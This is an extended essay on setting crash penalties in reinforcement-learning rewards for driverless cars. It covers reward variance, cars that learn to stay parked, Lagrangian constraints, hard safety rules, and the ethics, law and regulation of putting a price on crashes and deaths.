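When two cars with the same reward collide, each car's score should drop by the full cost of the crash, since either might have been able to prevent it. But a designer who adds up the scores of a whole fleet to see whether its trips are worth more than the harm they do should count the crash only once.

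## Training with a realistic crash penalty

In the dollar reward for a 5 km trip, arriving earns about $18 after costs and an average crash loses $224,000, so one crash offsets about 12,270 trips. In published rewards that include a bonus for arriving, a dozen trips or fewer offset a crash. Designers have practical reasons for keeping the penalty so low. A large penalty that rarely applies makes the return very noisy, and a car that still drives badly can avoid the penalty by not moving.

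### Rare crashes and noisy returns

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that a penalty can't make accidents extremely rare without making the learning problem unmanageable. Their example is a car learning to overtake. A drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking goes, and a drive with an accident scores −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average return by p × r. When p × r is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes scores higher than a careful one. To hold the accident probability at p, the designer must therefore set r far above 1/p.

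Suppose the target is one accident in a million drives. With a penalty of 1,000, accidents at that rate lower the average return by 0.001 points. A completed overtake can score 2 points more than a failed one, so one extra success in 2,000 attempts makes up for the accidents. With a penalty of 1 million, accidents lower the average by 1 point, which is half of what overtaking can gain. With a penalty of 10 million, they lower it by 10 points, which is more than overtaking can gain.

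The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone contribute p × r² to the average square, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). So

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr².

With a penalty of 10 million and an accident probability p of one in a million per drive, the variance of a drive's score is about 100 million and the standard deviation is about 10,000 points, even though every drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1. The car has one accident per million drives on average, and there is a 37% chance that a million drives include none.

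These numbers matter because the algorithm has to learn which actions to encourage from a limited batch of drives. A batch of 10,000 drives has a 99% chance of containing no accident, in which case nothing discourages recklessness. In the other 1% of batches, one drive typically scores −10 million while the rest together score at most 10,000, so the policy changes almost entirely according to what the car happened to do before the accident. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, is a standard way to reduce such noise, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

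The 1/p condition applies to a designer who starts from a target accident rate, and starting from crash costs instead gives a smaller penalty. American drivers in their fifties have a police-reported crash about once in 102,000 trips of 5 km, so 1/p is 102,000, while the official costs make a crash equal to 12,270 trips. Even with the smaller penalty, the cost per trip is noisy. At that crash rate it averages $2.19, with a standard deviation of about $700, and estimating that average to within 10% takes roughly 100 crashes, or 10 million trips.

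Pricing crashes by severity is more accurate than using a constant penalty, but it adds to the noise and makes the penalty harder to learn from. If one crash in 285 is fatal and costs $14.8 million, fatal crashes alone raise the standard deviation to about $2,700 per trip.

Simulators have grown a great deal since 2016. At the crash rate of drivers in their fifties, GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion km of training would contain about 3,100 crashes, plenty to estimate an average crash cost, but only about 11 would be fatal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use an example rate of one accident per billion trips, which for 5 km trips is one accident every 5 billion km.

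### A car that learns to stay parked

Early in training, the car crashes too often. Suppose it has learned to drive well enough to crash on one trip in 100. Under the dollar reward, it loses an average of about $2,200 per trip, while a parked car scores zero. Knox and colleagues point out that an algorithm that responds by keeping the car parked has correctly learned that its current driving isn't safe enough. But a parked car gets no practice, so it never becomes good enough to make driving worthwhile.

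Cornelisse and colleagues describe a related problem in the value function, the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward. If early experience consists mostly of collision penalties, the predictions can become too pessimistic. They recommend giving the car enough positive rewards as well, especially at the start of training.

Knox and colleagues argue against making the reward itself lenient, since the task is the same for a beginner. They suggest specifying the true reward with its full collision penalty, then training with a separate, smaller penalty that rises to the true value as the driving improves. Once the training penalty reaches that value, the best policy is the same as if the designer had used the full penalty from the start. They also suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.

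The following table shows how fast the training penalty could rise under the dollar reward. Each figure is the largest penalty at which a car with the listed crash rate still scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

| Trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty that still favours driving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $160 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $18,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $183,000 |

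The car can train with the full $224,000 crash penalty only after its crash rate falls below about one in 12,270 trips. Waiting until then to apply the full penalty keeps the car from learning to stay parked, but training is still noisy because the penalty is by then large and rare.

Knox and colleagues did not test the idea, and the closest evidence comes from simulated indoor robots. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trained a robot to find objects, then added a collision penalty of 0.5 points in a second stage. This avoided the excessive caution that appeared when the penalty applied from the start. The robot also learned to predict collisions, and its penalty was far smaller than a realistic crash penalty, so the result is better evidence for adding a penalty late than for raising it to a realistic value.

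### What happened when researchers changed the weights

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, varied the collision penalty. Their simulated car turns left at an intersection without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. It earned 1 point for completing the turn and, depending on the weights chosen, lost 1 to 5 points for a collision and up to 0.05 points per action. Each combination of weights produced a different balance of safety and speed. The best combinations formed a frontier along which the car could become safer only by becoming slower.

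The useful range of penalties was narrow. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was still faster than choosing at random among safe actions. At a penalty of 5, the car stayed where it started, although driving could still have earned more reward. Without a charge per action, a car that collided in 1% of turns would average 0.94 points per turn, compared with zero for standing still, and one of the trained policies had a collision rate of 0.96%. Training evidently got stuck, even though a collision cancelled the reward from only five turns.

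Putting more weight on safety can also lead to more crashes. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to recover from a skid on a slippery road and steer around obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. They changed one reward weight at a time, retrained the car, and counted the runs in which it recovered without a crash.

| Term in the reward | Lower weight | Original weight | Higher weight |
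|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles (0.4, 0.8, 1.2) | 78% | 81.8% | 65% |
| Progress (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 59% | 81.8% | 73% |
| Stability and comfort (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 38% | 81.8% | 66% |

Raising the weight on distance from obstacles by half cut the success rate by about 17 percentage points. Lee and Kong suggest that the car became too cautious to make the manoeuvres it needed. The original weights were hard to improve on because in 87 of the 91 failures the obstacles left no physically possible way past. Each changed setting had only 100 test runs, so the difference between 78% and 81.8% could easily be chance. The penalty for a crash stayed at 50 points throughout, so the experiment measured only the effect of the other reward terms.

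In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) raised the collision penalty itself, but for a robot arm rather than a car. The simulated arm reaches for a target past two pillars that it can't sense. It loses points for every time step it spends inside a pillar and earns 5 points for reaching the target. Hao trained it with pillars of 30 mm radius and tested it with thicker ones.

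| Penalty per step in a pillar | Training runs | Closest approach | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus a penalty for being near a pillar | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the penalty 50 times as large reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%. It hardly helped with the thickest pillars, and only two of the ten training runs produced an arm that got past them safely at least half the time. The collision penalty gave the arm no reason to keep its distance, so it learned to pass close to the surface. The proximity penalty fixed this in all 30 runs but made the path about 19% longer. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm without the proximity penalty collided every time.

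Cutting the collision coefficient tenfold in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also had a fairly small effect, so the response to this weight is often weak as well as uneven. None of the experiments used a crash penalty anywhere near a realistic one. They support the designers' complaint that a higher penalty doesn't reliably improve safety, but they can't show what would happen if the penalty rose gradually to $224,000.

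### A limit on collisions

Designers can also set a limit on collisions and let the algorithm find the penalty that meets it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the general problem, which keeps reward and cost separate. For a car, the problem is to maximise average progress while keeping average collisions at or below the limit, d.

The usual method combines the two with a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

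score = progress − λ × (collisions − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is a constant, so the highest-scoring policy is the same as under a collision penalty of λ. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. It raises λ when collisions exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below the limit, but never lets λ drop below zero.

If this settles at a value λ* where the best policy has exactly d collisions, no other policy can score higher at λ*. A policy with one more collision therefore gains at most λ* in progress, and a policy with one fewer loses at least λ*. If the best possible progress changes smoothly with the limit, λ* is the progress gained per extra collision allowed. Economists call this a shadow price. *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011) gives the example of a factory with limited machine time, where the shadow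 price is the most a manager would pay for another hour. *CLAUSE* (2025) states the same result for reinforcement learning with limits on computing resources.

The driverless shuttle illustrates how this affects the exchange rate. In 1,000 one-hour shifts, it covers 40,000 km with one collision under its cautious policy and 42,000 km with five collisions under its bold policy. The operator can use different policies on different shifts, or leave the shuttle parked.

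| Collisions allowed per 1,000 shifts | Best plan | Distance | Shadow price (km per collision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half parked, half cautious | 20,000 km | 40,000 |
| 3 | Half cautious, half bold | 41,000 km | 500 |
| 10 | All bold | 42,000 km | 0 |

At a collision limit of three, the multiplier is 500 km per collision, or 500,000 points at 1 point per metre. The cautious and bold policies score the same at this penalty. Tightening the limit to 0.5 makes the penalty 80 times as high, because the shuttle then has to give up whole shifts. The penalty still sets how much distance a collision is worth, but it now depends on the traffic and the car's skill as well as on the designer's choice. A designer can compare this penalty with one based on crash costs, and change the limit if the two are far apart.

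The example also shows why meeting a limit can be easier than tuning a penalty. A fixed penalty below 500,000 points selects the bold policy, which has five collisions. A penalty between 500,000 and 40 million selects the cautious policy, which has one, and a higher penalty leaves the shuttle parked, with none. No fixed penalty reliably gives three collisions. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, reports the same problem in an experiment with a 70% target. Every penalty in its sweep either missed the target or overshot it and reduced accuracy, while the Lagrangian method reached the target over a wide range of settings.

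### Multipliers during training

Training with a limit on the crash rate still requires observing crashes. To enforce a limit of one collision per million drives, the algorithm has to measure a rate that low, which takes millions of drives.

The multiplier can also make training unstable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that it tends to overshoot and oscillate, so the agent repeatedly breaks the limit while learning. The standard update reacts late because it adds up past violations. Their version also responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing, which reduces the oscillation.

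The multiplier often starts at zero, like the gradual penalty that Knox and colleagues propose. But their penalty stays low until the car drives well, while the multiplier rises fastest when the car is crashing most. That rise could bring back the problem of the parked car.

*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports a similar instability. It trained simulated cars on manoeuvres including lane changes, and started the multiplier at 5 in two Lagrangian methods. When the car broke a safety limit, the multiplier grew quickly and made the policy updates erratic. Starting values between 4 and 6 made one of the methods track its path less well without a significant gain in safety. The comparison used one training run per method. Training changes the multiplier from its starting value, so the 5 can't be used as the crash penalty.

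Even a final multiplier is a penalty per crash only if the limit counts crashes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead limits a danger score between 0 and 1 that rises before the car hits anything. The algorithm can learn far more from this score than from rare collisions, but a multiplier on it would be a penalty per unit of danger. Converting that into kilometres per crash would require knowing how often the danger ends in a collision.

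A limit on the average also allows a car to take serious risks in a few situations if it is careful in the rest. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection to using a single multiplier, and learns a separate one for each situation. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does the same for highway driving. Its multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite where it is right at the limit, and infinite where no action can keep it within the limit. The software treats any value above a set threshold as infinite. With a separate multiplier for each situation, the exchange rate changes from moment to moment, so no single figure can describe it.

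### Rules outside the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude from their variance argument that safety should not depend on the reward at all. In their design, the learned part chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which cars to let through. A conventional planner then looks for a path that fits these desires, subject to hard constraints that learning can't change. The path may not leave the road or come close to where the planner predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time. No amount of progress makes a forbidden path acceptable, so there is no finite exchange rate between progress and breaking a constraint.

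The constraints are only as reliable as the predictions they depend on. Choosing the required gap between cars also still means trading safety against progress, because a larger gap prevents more crashes but also rules out more merges. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed the system merging in simulated traffic, but they describe this as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

Bouton and colleagues set the boundary as a probability of completing the turn without a collision. Before training, they used a model of the intersection to calculate the highest achievable probability for each situation and action. The car could then choose only actions above 99.99%, or the safest available action if there were none, so reinforcement learning was needed only to make the turn fast.

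| Method, with a car and a pedestrian | Collisions | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Learned, with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice of permitted actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| Learned, permitted actions only | 0.00% | 28.5 |

Compared with the collision penalty, the restriction added 6.3 time steps per turn and prevented about one collision every 104 turns, or about 660 extra time steps for each collision avoided. With only a pedestrian to avoid, the restricted car was both safer and faster, possibly because it had less to learn.

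Among the permitted actions, extra risk carries no penalty, so an action with a 0.009% chance of a collision is treated the same as one with no risk. No benefit can justify an action past the threshold. The ethical judgement therefore lies entirely in the choice of 99.99%, which would allow a car making ten such turns a day to crash about once every three years. The test can't confirm that the car meets this standard, because a car with a true collision rate of 0.03% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 turns without a collision. The guarantee also assumes that real drivers and pedestrians behave like those in the model.

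### Choosing the weights after training

If a network receives the reward weights as an input, as in the systems by Sisask and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues, the operator can choose the exchange rate after seeing how the car drives at each setting. If official crash costs changed, the operator would need to change the setting but not retrain the network. But training with weights of up to 12,270 trips per crash brings back the noise and the parked cars, at least for the simulated drivers with the highest weights.

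Systems can let passengers adjust the driving style without letting them change the crash penalty. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one network that accepts weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness during the drive. At the same junction, the car's peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 m/s² in aggressive mode and 0.9 m/s² in comfort mode. The collision penalty is part of a fixed core reward that these weights don't affect.

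The passenger's choice still changes how much driving time makes up for a crash, because it changes the reward for ordinary driving. A collision loses at least 10 points, including 5 for ending the drive early. With full weight on speed, the speed term gives a car at its target speed 1.75 points every tenth of a second, which makes up 10 points in about 0.6 seconds. With full weight on comfort, a perfectly smooth ride earns 1.2 points every tenth of a second and takes about 0.8 seconds, if the core reward counts equally in both cases. To keep this time the same for every passenger, the designer would have to adjust the collision penalty whenever the style weights change.

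## Objections to pricing crashes, and who should set the price

A passenger who switches the car from comfort to speed also changes how much risk it poses to people outside, who have no say. More accurate crash costs wouldn't fix that. Some critics object to how a single price affects particular people, and others object to letting a company set it.

### When a death is nearly certain

An official value of a statistical life doesn't entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill somebody, hence Goodall's suggestion that the value should rise steeply with the probability of death. To see what this would do to a reward, suppose that the car loses the following for each person it endangers:

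penalty = p × V × 1,000^p

Here p is the person's chance of dying and V is the ordinary value of a statistical life. The last factor is close to 1 for small risks and reaches an arbitrarily chosen 1,000 when death is certain.

| Chance of death | Ordinary penalty | Rising penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 V | 0.000001 V |
| 1% | 0.01 V | 0.011 V |
| 10% | 0.1 V | 0.2 V |
| 50% | 0.5 V | 15.8 V |
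| 100% | 1 V | 1,000 V |

Everyday driving would hardly change, because its risks are so small. But with a rising penalty, the total loss can be lower when a risk is spread over more people, even if more of them die. Exposing one person to a 50% chance of death loses 15.8 V, while exposing 1,000 people to a 1% chance each loses only 10.7 V, although it kills ten people on average. A factor smaller than 1,000 would make such cases rarer, but any value that rises with p produces some.

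The result also depends on the time step. Suppose a danger lasts one second and has a 50% chance of killing somebody. If the car applies the formula once to the whole second, it loses 15.8 V. If it applies the formula every tenth of a second, the chance in each step is about 7%, and the expected loss over the second is only 0.8 V. With an ordinary penalty, the expected loss is 0.5 V for either time step.

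It therefore seems better to keep the ordinary penalty for small risks and write a separate rule for emergencies. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives an example. Once the software predicts that the car will hurt somebody, it may still try to reduce the harm, but it may not choose a path that hurts anyone who wasn't already in danger. The car couldn't swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen concede that this rule probably isn't optimal in a utilitarian sense, but defend it on the grounds that nobody agrees on what would be. A designer would still have to decide how likely the harm must be before the rule replaces the penalty.

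The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) takes a similar line. The commission's members, who included a former constitutional judge, car company executives and a bishop, rejected sacrificing one person to save several others. But they thought programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if it lowered every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows before a crash who the victims will be, so such programming is in everyone's interest, much like a compulsory vaccine that harms a few recipients. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger.

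### Who gains and who bears the risk

Cars can easily fail the condition that everyone's risk falls equally. Goodall describes a 2014 patent for a car in the middle lane of a freeway, between a large truck and a small car. The car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage than hitting the truck. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes as a result, without having been asked whether they accept the added risk.

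A total can hide this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose driving in the centre of the lane results in one $300,000 truck crash and one $100,000 small-car crash, and moving over cuts truck crashes to 0.7 but raises small-car crashes to 1.5. The total cost falls from $400,000 to $360,000, so a reward based on crash costs favours moving over, although people in small cars have 50% more crashes. Much of the benefit probably goes to the driverless car's own passengers, who would fare badly in a collision with a truck.

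Goodall borrows questions about such cases from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A driver who speeds on an empty road is all three. The small car's driver, by contrast, bears the extra risk while others benefit and decide.

Crash costs can also penalise people for being careful or poor. If a car that minimises crash costs must hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one with a helmet, whose injuries would probably cost less. A car that keeps a longer gap behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash may hit smaller, cheaper cars more often.

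A designer can answer part of this objection by giving extra weight to harm to some people. In the lane example, moving over saves $90,000 in truck crashes and adds $50,000 in small-car crashes, so it stops being worthwhile if harm to people in small cars counts more than 1.8 times as much. Choosing that weight is a judgement about fairness, and no table of crash costs contains it. Still, human drivers also edge away from trucks, and nobody calculates who is worse off as a result. With explicit costs, a company can calculate this before it releases the software.

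Another answer is to limit the risk to each group. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. To show why, Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses.

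The draft safety principles in the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) would have driverless cars avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When the department asked for evidence in 2025, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the relevant question supported a principle of equality and fairness. Many wanted every group to become safer, not just the average road user. The draft wording is weaker because it allows a group's risk to rise, as long as the increase isn't disproportionate. Its effect would depend on how regulators define the groups. A check on pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants would miss the lane example if it counted people in small and large cars together.

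### Whose decision it is

Himmelreich (2020) argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that these choices are political, using the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. A single turn carries a negligible risk, but a large fleet makes enough of them to injure people. Driving round the block is safer but takes longer.

At official prices, a one-minute detour to avoid a left turn costs an average carload 55 cents. The car should therefore turn left unless the turn adds more than a one in 406,000 chance of an average police-reported crash. One company could set this rule for a whole city with a single line of code. If its fleet made a million such turns a day at exactly that level of risk, it would save about 16,700 hours of travel a day and cause about 900 extra crashes a year.

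Himmelreich doesn't think a moral theory can settle the matter, because people reasonably disagree about which theory is right and should have some freedom to act on their own views. Surveys and observed behaviour aren't enough either. They can reveal unfair preferences, such as drivers yielding more readily to pedestrians of some races than others, and they don't tell us how to resolve disagreements. The same argument applies to the value of a statistical life, which is estimated mostly from the extra pay workers accept for taking risks. Their choices don't settle what risks a company may impose on pedestrians. Himmelreich wants companies to open decisions about safety and liberty to democratic influence, through regulation, public deliberation or the participation of those affected.

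The German Ethics Commission also left the balance to democratic decision. Its members wanted the protection of individuals to come before other utilitarian considerations but denied that safety must always come before freedom.

Himmelreich also suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters. This suits comfort better than crash risk, because a passenger who lowered the crash penalty would mostly be increasing the risk to other people.

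Official crash prices have somewhat more public authority than a company's own weights, because governments already use them to choose between road and bridge projects. But nobody adopted them to instruct driverless cars, and a government that wanted to use them that way would need to say so and let people object.

Public control also requires regulators to know what the trade-off is. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) make the same argument about a different trade-off, between how quickly a car decides and how accurately it understands its surroundings. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors gave conflicting information for more than six seconds, and the software had no adequate way to resolve the conflict in time.

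Cooper and Levy worry that engineers settle such questions deep in the software, where the public can't debate them. They call on computer scientists to build tools that would help regulators set standards before cars go on sale and assign responsibility after a crash. The need is greatest in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and the safety agency's main power is to order recalls. Drug companies, by contrast, must submit trial results before selling a new drug.

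They caution that speed and accuracy don't correspond neatly to efficiency and safety, but their argument for openness applies to reward weights too. A regulator could require companies to report how many hours of travel offset each type of crash. It would also need to test the trained car, since a car may drive much more or less safely than its reward suggests.

In Britain, a 2024 law requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles for driverless cars, and the public can comment on the ten in the draft. None of them sets a price on crashes in hours or money. The Department for Transport made a broader trade-off itself. It proposed the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and rejected a higher one partly because that could delay driverless cars and the safety benefits it expects from them.

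### The negligence test

Courts have their own way of weighing a precaution against a risk. Under a common test for negligence, somebody may be liable for failing to take a precaution if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

A reward in dollars makes the same comparison when it weighs the time lost by slowing down against the expected cost of the crashes that slowing prevents.

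In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose a way to calculate the test for autonomous systems. They define the burden as the difference in expected reward between the car's own plan and the plan a "reasonable" driverless car would follow. Experts would agree on what behaviour is reasonable in each type of situation. If the burden is smaller than the expected loss, the harm counts as reasonably foreseeable and the company could be liable.

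In both of their examples, a driverless car hits a child who has run into the road after a ball. In the first, the car was speeding on a quiet street. In the second, it was below the speed limit on a busy highway, but a sudden stop would have caused a rear-end crash. The probabilities are for the last moment when the car could have acted, which was three seconds before impact on the street and two seconds before impact on the highway.

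| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the car's own plan | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of the reasonable plan | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Chance of killing the child | 60% | 45% |
| Expected loss | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |
| Foreseeable? | Yes | No |

The results are plausible, but they depend heavily on the reward. If the burden is in dollars, as the comparison requires, braking for the child on the quiet street costs as much as 845 hours of travel. Because the burden comes partly from the car's own reward, a company could make a precaution look unreasonable by giving too much weight to speed and comfort. If the burden on the quiet street were 42 times as large, the child's death would count as unforeseeable. Having a regulator set the prices would remove that loophole.

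Both sides of the comparison also need the same price for a death. Kraus and colleagues use the National Safety Council's economic cost of $1.87 million, which leaves out lost quality of life. With the official $13.7 million, the expected loss on the highway rises to about $6.2 million, more than three times the burden. But most of that burden comes from the danger to the car's own passengers, so applying the higher price to them too would raise it and might well restore the original result.

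Passing this test isn't always a defence. Koopman and Widen note that American courts treat an unexcused traffic violation as negligence in itself. A car that runs a red light and kills someone would be at fault even if stopping would have saved little on average, and even if the fleet had prevented many deaths elsewhere.

### How jurors react to a priced life

A company that writes down a price for a death may be punished for it in court. The best-known case is the Ford Pinto. According to the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by the economist Kip Viscusi, Ford valued each burn death at $200,000, a figure taken from court damages. At that value, a design change to stop the fuel tank catching fire cost three times as much as the benefit from the lives it would save, whereas a value of about $600,000 would have justified the change. Jurors learned that it would have cost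 $11 per car.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. One reason was that the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident, in versions that differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Even a sound analysis didn't make punitive damages less likely. Companies that followed government practice and used a higher value of life received larger penalties, apparently because jurors used the higher number as a starting point for the award. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) describes two further experiments in which mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost. The size of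 the award depended on how the analysis was presented, and jurors did not follow model instructions meant to produce efficient awards.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the 2000 result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. The result also differs from a real verdict because the participants responded to a short scenario, not a full trial. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised a related study by Hastie and Viscusi for arguing too strongly for reform on the basis of this kind of research.

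If the finding holds, companies have a reason not to calculate a price. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames the courts' hostility for the lack of systematic safety analysis at General Motors, which recalled cars with defective ignition switches in 2014. Cooper and Levy cite a count of at least 124 deaths from the defect, which the company had concealed for ten years. Not having a price didn't protect those people. The company accepted some deaths to avoid the cost of a repair when it left the switches in place, whether or not anyone calculated the saving per death.

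The trade-off is even harder to avoid in a driving reward, because the designer has to write the weights into the code. A lawyer who obtained MetaDrive's default reward could tell a jury that its crash penalty equals the reward for driving five metres. That might sound worse than an official value for a death, though Viscusi's results suggest that the official value wouldn't help the company much either.

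Viscusi proposes that companies use the government's value of a statistical life and that the law protect their product risk analyses. For driving rewards, this protection would make sense only if it covered the calculation and not the resulting behaviour. Otherwise a company could put the right price on a crash in the reward, train the car badly, and escape liability for the crashes.

### A floor as well as a price

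A price alone puts no limit on harm. If passengers valued their time highly enough, a reward could favour a fleet that crashed more often than human drivers. The German Ethics Commission ruled this out by demanding a "positive balance of risks", under which a government should license driverless cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than the human average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

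These standards set a minimum level of safety, but they don't specify how a car should drive once it exceeds that minimum. If Waymo's human benchmark were the only requirement, the company could let its injury crashes rise more than fivefold to save its passengers time.

The floor is also easier to pass if the comparison favours the driverless car. Koopman and Widen note that death rates in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. They warn that automatic emergency braking could make a new driverless car safer than the average older car even if its computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

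A designer can combine the two approaches by ruling out driving styles that fail a minimum safety standard for any group, then choosing the remaining style with the lowest total cost of time and crashes. The following table uses made-up crash rates per million kilometres. Time costs $33.14 an hour, a crash between vehicles costs $200,000 and hitting a pedestrian costs $1.3 million.

| Driving | Vehicle crashes | Pedestrians hit | Hours | Total cost |
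|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 2.0 | 0.10 | | |
| Fast | 1.2 | 0.12 | 20,000 | $1.059 million |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.08 | 23,000 | $1.066 million |
| Slow | 0.9 | 0.07 | 25,000 | $1.100 million |

Choosing by price alone leads to the fast style, which hits more pedestrians than human drivers do. This style would pass a floor for total harm, because its crashes cost $396,000 compared with $530,000 for human drivers, but it fails a separate floor for pedestrians. The other two styles pass, and choosing between them by price leads to the medium one.

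The pedestrian floor has the same effect here as adding a little over $185,000 to the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. This surcharge acts as the multiplier in constrained training, and it is zero when the cheapest driving style already meets the floor. The crash penalty is therefore never less than the basic crash cost, and it is higher when a group would otherwise be worse off than under human driving.

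A regulator could set the minimum crash penalties and the floors, and leave companies free to use higher penalties and passengers free to choose how smooth the ride is. It could check the penalties in a reward before the car had driven anywhere, but checking the floors would take much longer. Over Waymo's 437 million km, cars would hit about 44 pedestrians at the human benchmark rate in the table and about 35 with the medium style, a difference that could easily be chance. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. Its draft principles instead describe how a car should behave.
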